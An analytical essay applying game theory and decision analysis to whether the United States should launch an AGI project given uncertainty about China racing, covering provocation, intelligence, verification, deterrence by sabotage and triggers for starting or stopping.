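- Exactly one country is certain to develop AGI.
- There are only two countries, and their governments decide how fast their companies go.
- Each country chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen.
- Both have the same payoffs, the same information and the same view of the risks.
- Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first.
- The danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and whichever of them wins.

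The assumption that both governments see the danger the same way is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about the balance of power, and governments could just as easily disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington puts c at 40 and Beijing puts it at 15. China will then accelerate regardless of what it expects the United States to do. American officials would prefer mutual restraint, but if they knew how Beijing saw the danger, they would have to put p at close to 100% and accelerate as well. So p depends partly on how dangerous China's leaders think AGI is, and an analyst who studies only their ambitions could estimate p badly.

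The assumption of a fixed danger favours racing because it means that a careful American effort that beats a reckless Chinese one is just as dangerous as a Chinese win. Suppose instead that the danger arises only if the winner accelerated. Accelerating against a racing China then gives up the chance of a safe American win, which reduces the gain from g to g − xc. With the same values of A, B and x, the United States should always accelerate if c is below about 27 and never if c is above 80. When c is 60, the threshold for p is 83%, compared with 67% in the original model.

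Abraham and colleagues also let countries change their minds, by adding a version with many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. In one strategy, both countries keep to the normal pace until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first gets a head start for only one round, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. If ordinary AI earns a country the same amount at either pace, then under their formula restraint lasts as long as c is larger than g multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in any one round.

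With g at 20 and c at 15, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. Over many rounds, restraint can last if the chance of AGI in each round is below 75%. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. If that takes six months, restraint could hold for years and then break down when AGI seemed months away. Restraint also breaks down if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither side can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat then. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

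### How much trust restraint needs

The payoff table for Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma contains a slip. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a country that holds back against a racing rival gets 2 and the racer gets 0. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter. But Katzke and Futerman write that a country should race if its rival does, which fits the table only if the column player's payoff comes first.

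With the payoffs in that order, the break-even probability is the 89% given earlier, so a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back.

Most of that tolerance comes from the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, compared with 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game is still a stag hunt in that case, but restraint requires far more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1, a country should hold back only if it was at least 91% sure that its rival would too. Showing that a race is a stag hunt therefore leaves largely open whether a country should hold back.

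The LessWrong post has a similar gap. In its model, a country gains W if it wins the race with an AI it can control, and loses W if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its AI (doom), both countries get D, a large negative number. If nobody builds, both get 0. When its rival holds back, a country gains by building only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + |D|). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post cites estimates of 10% or more from both Amodei and Elon Musk.

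A commenter objects that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole future as it liked. The change would then come at a 50% chance of doom. This is close to the view of the writer Hunter Ash, which the post quotes and sets out to rebut. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. On this view, deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

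The author concludes that an agreement is feasible anywhere above the change-over point. But just above it, a country would need almost complete trust in its rival. The post's payoffs lead to the same threshold as RAND's, with d as the chance of doom, (1 − d)W in place of g, and d|D| in place of c. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the results are:

| Chance of doom | When building is better |
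|---|---|
| 10% or less | Always |
| 11% | p above 10% |
| 20% | p above 56% |
| 50% | p above 89% |

The author is also right that however bad losing would be, it can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival holds back cannot lose. But Ash's worry has some force, because a country that fears losing should still be quicker to build. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at a 20% chance of doom would fall from 56% to 38%.

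Both models also assume that holding back includes stopping private companies. If it does not, Beijing might not see it as restraint, and the benefits of mutual restraint would be much smaller.

### If China is certain to race

Some models make racing unavoidable by leaving out the shared danger of losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and loss of control a more distant one. Any country that slows down for safety is then less secure by definition, and a prisoner's dilemma follows. Someone who thinks losing control is as urgent a threat as China would reject the measure this conclusion depends on.

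*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, finds that the risk of a catastrophe for both countries doesn't stop either from deploying AGI. Suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of working as its developers intend, costs 10 to deploy, and gives its whole value V to whoever deploys it first. If it fails, both countries lose 1,000. Deploying first is worth 0.8V − 200 − 10, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. The expected loss of 200 cancels out, so each country would rather deploy first whenever V is above 12.5, even though deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 262.5.

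Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", because within it each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss from it is 10,000 rather than 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 2,512.5.

The danger cancels out only because Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first. If the rival would also wait, a country that waited would get 0 rather than −200, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model concerns the choice to start a race, whereas his concerns the decision to deploy when the race is already under way. In effect he sets p at 100%. His result does not support a project if China is not racing, but it suggests that fear of catastrophe would do little to deter either country from deploying once both were close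 to AGI.

The result changes if one country thinks it is safer than the other. In Tan's example, if the US government thought an American AGI had an 80% chance of working properly and a Chinese one 70%, going first would be worth an extra 100 to it, which is the ten-point difference times the loss of 1,000. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AGI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Chinese leaders could also believe their own AGI would be safer, and then at least one side would be wrong.

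### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues' model allows for one country being ahead. Under their formulas, a state with an evenly matched rival should pause whatever the rival does if losing control would be more than 8.9 times as bad as winning safely would be good. That threshold falls to 1.8 for the United States if it would win 86% of the time when both countries behaved alike, with the other settings unchanged. The 86% is in line with the earlier estimate that a racing China would have a 14% chance of being first. The threshold is lower because the leader would probably win anyway, so cutting corners adds a risk of catastrophe but improves its chance of winning only a little.

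China is in the opposite position. It would race against a pausing United States unless losing control was more than about 3.5 times as bad as winning safely was good. If both governments put that ratio between 1.8 and 3.5, the United States should pause even though it can be sure that China will race. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A lead lets the United States be cautious, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it also weakens the argument for racing at all.

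Roussel and colleagues describe the pause as a moratorium, but their formulas give a pausing United States a 58% chance of beating a racing China. That fits a slower and safer American effort much better than a complete halt, because the United States could not win most of the time if it really stopped while China carried on.

### When a US project changes what China does

In the one-shot models, the two countries choose simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think China would respond, and their payoffs show how much that could matter. In their first set, which represents the case for racing, a country gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. If the probability p that China races is the same whatever the US does, racing is worth 4 − 2p to the US and holding back is worth 3 − 3p, so racing is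 better at every p.

Now suppose that China has a 90% chance of racing if the United States builds and a 20% chance if it does not:

- Building is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2.
- Holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.

Holding back is now better for the United States, although the payoffs are the same as before. The United States would still do better by racing whichever policy China chose, but racing makes China more likely to choose the policy that is worse for the United States.

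The margin of 0.2 deserves little weight, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their numbers only as a ranking of outcomes, while the calculation also depends on the distances between them. If a mutual race were worth 2.5 rather than 2, the ranking of the four outcomes would be the same, but building would be worth 2.65 and would again be the better choice. The 90% and 20% are also invented for illustration, since there is little evidence about how China would react.

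Their later payoffs, which add their objections to racing, make the reversal easier. The value of a mutual race falls to 1, and then the value of racing alone falls to 3. With China's chance of racing still at 20% if the United States holds back, the chance after a US project that would make holding back better is:

| Payoffs for neither racing, US alone, both, China alone | China's chance of racing after a US project |
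|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2, 0 | Above 80% |
| 3, 4, 1, 0 | Above 53% |
| 3, 3, 1, 0 | Above 30% |

If China is likely to race anyway, even a strong reaction to a US project does not make holding back the better choice, because the project can only provoke a race that would not otherwise happen. With the first set of payoffs, if the chance that China races without a US project is more than one in three, building is better however strongly China would react.

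#### What the reversal assumes

A hawk could object that if China has the same payoffs, it is in the same prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever Washington does. Both probabilities would then be 100%, and building would be worth 2 while holding back would be worth 0. The objection is right if Chinese leaders see the game as American hawks do, so the reversal in the example depends on their seeing it differently. They might prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, as in a stag hunt. Or they might think AGI is a long way off or would not be decisive, and change their minds if the United States started a huge programme to build it.

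Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mainly on this change in China's beliefs. They are more confident that a US project would affect what China believes than that it would affect China's real incentives, and they note that their payoff tables omit the effect on beliefs. The United States could therefore create a prisoner's dilemma by acting as though it were already in one.

For US restraint to influence China's choice, Chinese leaders must also be able to see whether the United States is building before they decide, and they must expect that restraint to last. If they thought the next president would start a project anyway, holding back would do little to reassure them.

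The two probabilities must also measure what the project would cause. A breakthrough that made AGI look close could prompt both the US to build and China to race, even if neither was reacting to the other. An analyst who saw both programmes begin within a few months might then wrongly conclude that the American one caused the Chinese one. If the US had held back, China would still have seen the breakthrough and might still have raced.

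China's reaction would also depend on what it expected the United States to do with AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game. One state knows whether it would use a decisive strategic advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not know. The model reverses an older one by Fearon, in which a state tries to show that it will fight if challenged. Here the state wants to show that it will not attack. A promise alone is not very convincing, since an aggressive state would make the same one, so a restrained state has to do something that an aggressive state would not be willing to do.

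#### The price of provocation

The same calculation works with F and M, but it needs one more number. Let K be how much worse off the United States is when both countries race than when neither does. If p₀ is China's chance of racing without a US project and p₁ is its chance with one, the expected advantage of building is:

p₀M − (1 − p₁)F − (p₁ − p₀)K

The last term represents the harm from provoking China. If the project has no effect on China, p₁ equals p₀, so the term is zero and the formula reduces to the original break-even rule.

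The earlier estimates put F at 15 before provocation, M at 47 and China's chance of racing at 26%, which narrowly favoured building. If K is 50, a project that raised China's chance of racing by more than about three percentage points would reverse that conclusion. If China's chance of racing without a project were 50%, the project would have to raise it by about 46 points to do so. Officials should therefore worry most about provocation when their estimate of China's chance of racing is close to the break-even probability, and much less when they are fairly sure China will race anyway.

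A project could also discourage China, if its leaders decided they could not catch up. Then p₁ would be lower than p₀, and the last term would count in favour of building. Officials who expect a project to deter China can therefore use the formula too.

### Sabotage and repeated play

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026), Philip Root models a United States and a China that can sabotage each other as well as race or hold back. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but when they choose only once, they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated choices, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

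The result changes only when Root adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, AI that does not do what its developers intend, and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for the two to cooperate on preventing that spread. Similarly, in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint becomes stable in a single round once c is larger than g. Root's work suggests that the shared danger may have to offset several other sources of instability as well as the value of coming first.

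Root and Abraham's team seem to disagree about repeated play, which makes outcomes worse in Root's models but can encourage restraint in the team's model. This may be because countries in Root's models can damage each other, while those in the team's model can only speed up. The threat of future punishment encourages restraint when the punishment is a faster race, but it may be less effective if a country can use sabotage to prevent its rival from ever responding.

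Mutual sabotage may also be harder to carry out than it appears in a game, for the reasons given in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. That paper, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. If Mazarr is right, the two countries might be less likely to attack each other's projects than Root's first model implies, but they would still have to choose whether to race.

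### Three analysts

A hawk, a sceptic and a safety-first analyst can use the same formula and each reach their usual conclusion. This invented example uses the earlier scale, on which China getting AGI first in a race is a loss of 100. Each percentage point added to the risk of losing control is a loss of 10, whether or not China is racing. All three analysts put the project's other net losses in a false alarm at 5.

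The hawk thinks a project would be worth 90 against a racing China, and that a longer lead would make losing control one percentage point less likely. The sceptic and the safety-first analyst both put that benefit at 47, but the sceptic thinks the project would make losing control one percentage point more likely, and the safety-first analyst thinks five points.

| | Hawk | Sceptic | Safety-first analyst |
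|---|---|---|---|
| China's chance of racing without a project | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| China's chance of racing with a project | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| F | −5 | 15 | 55 |
| M | 100 | 37 | −3 |
| K | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Expected advantage of building | 57.5 | −18.8 | −38 |
| Conclusion | Build | Do not build | Do not build |
| Chance of China racing without a project that would reverse it | None | Above 46% | None |
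| Effect on the risk of losing control that would reverse it | More than 4.8 points added | More than 0.9 points removed | Less than 1.2 points added |

(The second-last row keeps the size of China's reaction the same, at 10 points for the hawk and 20 for the others, up to a maximum of 100%.)

Only the sceptic would change sides because of new evidence about China's intentions. The hawk sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma and thinks the project is worth building even if China has no plans to race, while the safety-first analyst thinks a project is a mistake even if China is certain to race. Better intelligence about China's plans would therefore not narrow their disagreement.

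The hawk would be more open to evidence about the project itself. The hawk should not build if the project would be worth less than about 8 against a racing China, rather than 90, perhaps because private companies would win without it. The safety-first analyst should build if the project would be nearly as careful as the companies it replaced. The sceptic needs to know how China would react as well as what it intends. If China would not react, the sceptic should build once the chance that China is racing is above 29%, rather than 46%.

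## Choosing measures that hold up if the judgement is wrong

The hawk, the sceptic and the safety-first analyst each trusted their own estimate of the probability that China is racing, but a real official might not. The earlier estimate of 26% depends on likelihood ratios that are partly guesses, and officials who started with different odds could reach anything from 8% to 59% on the same evidence. But some ways of choosing don't need a probability, and some measures are useful whether or not China is racing.

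### Choosing without a probability

The table uses the earlier example, with F at 30 and M at 70, and includes the option of preparing a project without starting it. Decision theorists call the extra losses in such a table "regret".

| | China is racing | China is not racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Leave AGI to companies | 70 | 0 | 70 |

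Minimising the expected loss requires a value for p, but a rough estimate may be enough. Preparing is best when p is between 10% and 50%, so an official who will say only that p is between 15% and 45% can still choose to prepare. If the range is 30% to 70%, the official can't decide between preparing and building but can rule out leaving AGI to the companies.

Under the minimax regret rule, the official ignores p and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing. If the only options were building and leaving AGI to the companies, the official would build, because the largest regret from building is 30, compared with 70 from leaving AGI to the companies. With two options, the rule always gives the same answer as assuming that p is 50%, so an official with good evidence that p is only 5% would be ignoring that evidence. The result also depends on the invented losses.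 If preparing led to a loss of 35 against a racing China, the official would build.

A worst-case rule compares total losses instead of regrets, so the official also has to judge how bad a race would be even if the United States responded well. Suppose that loss is 50. The worst outcome is then a loss of 50 from building, 75 from preparing and 120 from leaving AGI to the companies, so the official builds, in effect acting as if China were certain to race.

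But the answer depends on which cases the official lists. If the official adds one in which an American project loses control of its AI, at a loss of 1,000, building has the worst outcome of all. If the companies could lose control too, every option has the same worst outcome, and the official can't use the rule to choose between them. People who already favour a project and people who oppose it tend to think of different worst cases, so the rule is unlikely to settle their argument.

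### What knowing the truth would be worth

An official who knew whether China was racing would always pick the better option and have no regret. The value of perfect information is therefore the expected loss that the official would otherwise accept. With only the two original options, it is:

- p × M below the break-even probability, where the official does not build and might miss a race
- (1 − p) × F above it, where the official builds and might be responding to a false alarm

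Intelligence is worth most at the break-even probability, where the two choices are equally good. With F at 30 and M at 70, that probability is 30%, and the intelligence is worth 0.3 × 70, or 21. Its value falls to 18.2 if p is 26%, 3.5 if p is 5%, and 3 if p is 90%.

Perfect information is worth less if the official can also prepare, because the official is no longer exposed to either large loss. When p is 26%, its value falls from 18.2 to 10.2. Its highest value falls from 21 to 15 and now occurs when p is 50%.

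Real intelligence is imperfect, and its value depends on how accurate it is. Suppose American agencies could judge China's AGI plans as well as they judged other countries' nuclear plans in the 1960s, when they warned of 77% of real programmes and gave false warnings in 8% of the other cases. With p at 26% and only the two original options, an official who built only after a warning would cut the expected loss from 18.2 to about 6, so the assessment would be worth about 12. If the agencies were only as good as they were in 1957 and 1958, a warning would raise p to 28%, still below the break-even probability of 30%. The official would not build either way, so the assessment would have no value for this decision.

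### When the government can afford to wait

Information is useful only if it arrives in time. If the government does not build now, it can still respond to a later Chinese race so long as:

time to detect the race + time to start a project < time China still needs

All three times are measured from when China begins to race. The time to start a project has to include the months before it has any effect, which can be much longer than the time it takes to sign an order.

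Suppose detection takes nine months, roughly how long China's prototype chipmaking machine stayed out of public view. Suppose also that a US project takes 12 months to start and China needs 24 months, half to install chips and half for research. Waiting then leaves three months to spare. If AI makes research three times as fast, China's research takes four months instead of 12, but American spies and lawyers may not work any faster.

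| | Detection | Starting a project | Time China needs | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at its earlier pace | 9 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| Research three times as fast | 9 | 12 | 16 | −5 |
| The same, with a project prepared | 9 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| The same, with faster detection as well | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

The earlier a government expects AI to automate research, the more it should be willing to spend on preparation and detection. In the RAND exercise about a Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months, an American project that took a year to start would have been too late even if spies had discovered the Chinese one on its first day. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its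 usual procedures. It would be better to work out how to do this before a crisis.

Nobody knows how long the last stage, from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, would take. Jason Ross Arnold warns in an AI Frontiers commentary, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that a laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months to years for this stage. A government that waits has time to respond if the stage takes years, but if it takes only a few months, even the well-prepared government in the last row of the table might be too late, unless it noticed the race before research became fully automated.

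### Better intelligence about China

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a body strictly separate from the people building AGI track China's progress, so that nobody could exaggerate it to justify going faster. This body, which might be an office in the Department of Defense, could use electricity-grid data to estimate how much power Chinese data centres consume, measure chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. She designed it for a project that already exists, but the government would find it more useful before deciding whether to start one.

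Although separation removes one motive for exaggeration, it may create another, because an office that exists to watch for a Chinese race to AGI has more work if there is one. The government could reduce this problem by asking the office for dated forecasts that others can check, and by paying a second team to argue the opposite case.

The office would also need to watch more than hardware. Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress on their own, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. In his example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

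DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, shows how hard it is to learn from such events. Arnold treats R1 as a missed warning, since senior officials from two administrations said it had surprised them. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the panic that followed as an overestimate of China, because later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends. Both may be right, since officials who had paid too little attention to DeepSeek could easily have overreacted once they noticed it.

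#### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Better information can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone. In the model, the danger can increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

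Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and 2, and each can give up between 0 and 1 for safety. Giving up 1 removes all danger and giving up nothing makes disaster certain. If each team thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster, the model gives these results:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
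| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, the leader can give up only as much for safety as its lead without being overtaken. A leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% chance of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance. An American effort could therefore become more reckless on news that China is close behind, and more careful on news that China is far behind.

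The effect depends on the numbers used. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the three chances are 50%, 67% and 67%, so once a team knows its own strength, learning about the rival adds no danger on average. The model also assumes that everyone is racing, so it leaves out the main benefit of intelligence about China, which is that the United States might discover there is no race.

### Securing laboratories and controlling chips

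Protecting American laboratories from theft is useful whether or not China is racing, and the government could help without taking over the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights.

Export controls are more mixed. If China is racing, they reduce its chance of winning and give Washington time, since delaying China by six months helps meet the waiting condition as much as detecting a race six months sooner. If it isn't, they cost American companies sales and may persuade Beijing that it needs its own chips and its own AGI. November's rule on renting chips to Chinese companies could have all of these effects at once.

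A rough calculation shows how much controls can provoke China before they do more harm than good. In the worst-case example, leaving AGI to private companies led to a total loss of 120 if China raced. If controls halve that loss to 60, they reduce the expected loss as long as the chance of a race less than doubles. If it starts at 26%, for example, it must stay below 52%. Lost sales would lower that limit somewhat. Controls that China can easily evade are harder to defend, because they might provoke it almost as much while barely slowing it down.

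### Triggers for starting and stopping

The government could publish in advance the kinds of evidence that would make it start a project and the kinds that would make it stop. If China were not racing, this could reassure Beijing, which would know what to avoid. Officials would also find it harder to treat every new Chinese model as an emergency.

When preparing is an option, building is best only if the probability that China is racing is above 50%. For an official who starts at 26%, evidence would have to be at least 2.8 times as likely if China is racing as if it is not to change the decision. By the earlier estimates, a large pooling of chips for one or two laboratories is easily strong enough evidence, with a ratio of about 17, but advice to researchers not to visit the United States is too weak.

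If China is racing, publishing the triggers would show it what to hide. The government could publish the general signs it is watching for and keep its exact thresholds and detection methods secret. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this kind of ambiguity in their own proposal, pointing out that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But they accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

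#### When to stop

The threshold for stopping a project differs from the threshold for starting one. By the time its directors learn that China may not be racing, they will already have spent much of the money and done much of the diplomatic damage, and stopping would not undo either. If continuing would add a loss of only 20 in a false alarm, rather than 30, the directors should continue so long as p is above 22%. But the risk of losing control grows as a project gets closer to AGI, so continuing could add a larger loss. If it would add 60, they should stop once p falls below 46%.

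Hastings-Woodhouse describes a detailed system for stopping on safety grounds. Technical staff would have to make a positive case that a model was safe at several checkpoints:

- before its main training
- after that training
- before the project used it internally
- before it gained access to more systems or data

An expert board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The president could also order a halt.

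This would force the project to keep checking whether its AI was safe, but not whether China was still racing. The board would deal only with technical safety, and she gives diplomacy and intelligence to other bodies. A project justified by a race with China should also have to show at each checkpoint that the race exists, and should end by default if it can't. Most Manhattan Project scientists stayed after Germany dropped out of the race, and no rule required anyone to reconsider.

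She also wants a plan for after a pause. If the project stopped because of an imminent danger, the government would tell China, ideally with evidence China could verify, and begin talks on a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. That would be much easier if the two countries already had a way to check each other's compliance.

### Agreements that both sides can check

Barnett and Scher recommend building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development around the world, before governments agree that they want to use it. They expect that governments will need to use it, but the argument for having the option does not depend on that. If China is not racing, a verified agreement could help keep it that way. If it is racing, it might refuse to sign, but the refusal would itself be some evidence of its intentions. (It would be weak evidence,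 because a China that was not racing might also refuse to let Americans into its data centres.)

Preparation matters because there is not yet a usable technology for checking compliance. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run would leave no comparable physical trace in a data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into AI chips, so that a chip would need a licence to run or could not join a large cluster. A more flexible design could block whatever operations an agreement prohibited. Its proponents think they could have convincing prototypes after about 18 months of concerted work, while RAND expects chip controls in general to take several years to develop and deploy.

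The government could start this work in a national laboratory, outside any AGI project, and share much of it with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions even though they still had missiles aimed at each other.

#### Transparency against security

A more basic obstacle may be that an inspection can reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it makes either side vulnerable. If proving compliance takes more transparency than either side can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal even if both would prefer one.

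AI may often fail this test. An inspector who could tell exactly what a data centre was computing might also learn how to copy it, or where to attack it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose getting around this with a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to have recognisable features, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to valuable markets. These features would help inspectors tell a weapon from a commercial product, but would not help them tell whether a civilian laboratory was about to build AGI.

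Controls on chips could do more if a chip could confirm that its owner had followed the rules without revealing anything else about what the chip was used for. Both countries would still have to trust the chips, and the United States would have as much reason to suspect a control designed by Huawei as China would to suspect one designed in America.

### Riding out a rival's AGI

The Rideout strategy, which combines resilience with defences against AI-enabled forces, would limit the damage if China got AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration for it from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for treating resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

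Suppose the Rideout strategy costs 5 whether or not China races, and reduces the total loss from a Chinese race from 120 to 90. The strategy is worth adopting if the chance of a race is above 17%, and at lower chances too if the same defences would stop criminals and terrorists.

Such a strategy would hold up well if officials were wrong about China, but it would do much worse if they were wrong about AGI. If superintelligence could overcome any defence within months, the 5 would help very little. Michael Mazarr's similar proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* openly assumes that this won't happen. He expects advanced AI to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across different fields, so that neither country ever faces a single moment of defeat. He would also have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and have the US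 keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. His plan therefore depends partly on American companies staying competitive.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal would try to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence alone. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Nolan (2025) reports that they opposed an American AGI project on the grounds that rivals would try to stop it rather than accept permanent inferiority (*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

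They called their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world with AI, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. If the threat deterred everyone, the United States would not have to build AGI first to be safe.

That makes it attractive to an official who is unsure about China. If China is not racing, there is nothing to sabotage, and if it is, the United States can respond without a project. But the official needs stronger evidence to attack than to build. Suppose a mistaken attack would cause a loss of 200, because it might start a war, while a justified one would avoid a loss of 70. An attack is then worthwhile only if p is above 74%, compared with 30% for building in the two-option example.

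Critics doubt that governments could get such evidence. AI Frontiers points out that development may be spread across many laboratories, and that a country trying to avoid sabotage would hide its progress or spread false information. Spying to check on a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both countries study ambiguous signs and fear waiting too long. He adds that a country might rush to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

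Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examine the argument's premises. Hendrycks and Khoja say the two critics question whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart, and whether governments would see the danger early enough to act.

They reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments that feared a rival's AI would consider sabotage anyway, and agreed-upon warnings and gradually stronger responses would make them less likely to panic. They also name a line countries should not cross, which is letting a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without human involvement. They see the arrangement as a way to give countries some years to work out stronger verification methods.

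This line helps with the problem of judging China, because the United States would need to know what Chinese computers are doing rather than what Chinese leaders want. But a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one that answers customers' questions. American laboratories are also ahead, so they would probably reach the line first. If the United States adopted MAIM, it would have to restrain its own companies or expect China to sabotage them.

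The proposal also conflicts with better security. Barnett and Scher note that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this, and want countries to avoid protecting their AI in ways that others might see as a serious escalation. An official who doubts that the threat of sabotage would work should protect the laboratories properly, because security is useful in more of the possible cases.

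### When preparation looks like racing

The security dilemma also applies to a government that prepares a project while hoping not to need it, because it may appear to Beijing to have already decided to build. Chinese satellites can photograph a cleared site and a new power line, but the images won't show that the president hasn't signed the order.

In the earlier figures, with p at 26%, the expected loss is 8 lower from preparing than from leaving AGI to the companies. If the United States loses 50 in a race even when it responds well, each percentage point that preparing adds to the chance of a race adds 0.7 to the expected loss. Preparing is therefore still better unless the provocation raises that chance by more than about 11 points.

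The government can reduce the risk of alarming China by choosing its preparations carefully. Legal drafting and better intelligence give China little reason for alarm, and research on verification might even reassure it. Reserving chips and several gigawatts of electricity would look far more like a race. Although these reservations would probably save the most time if the government had to start a project, it would make sense to delay them until the evidence of a Chinese race was stronger, provided that waiting still left enough time.
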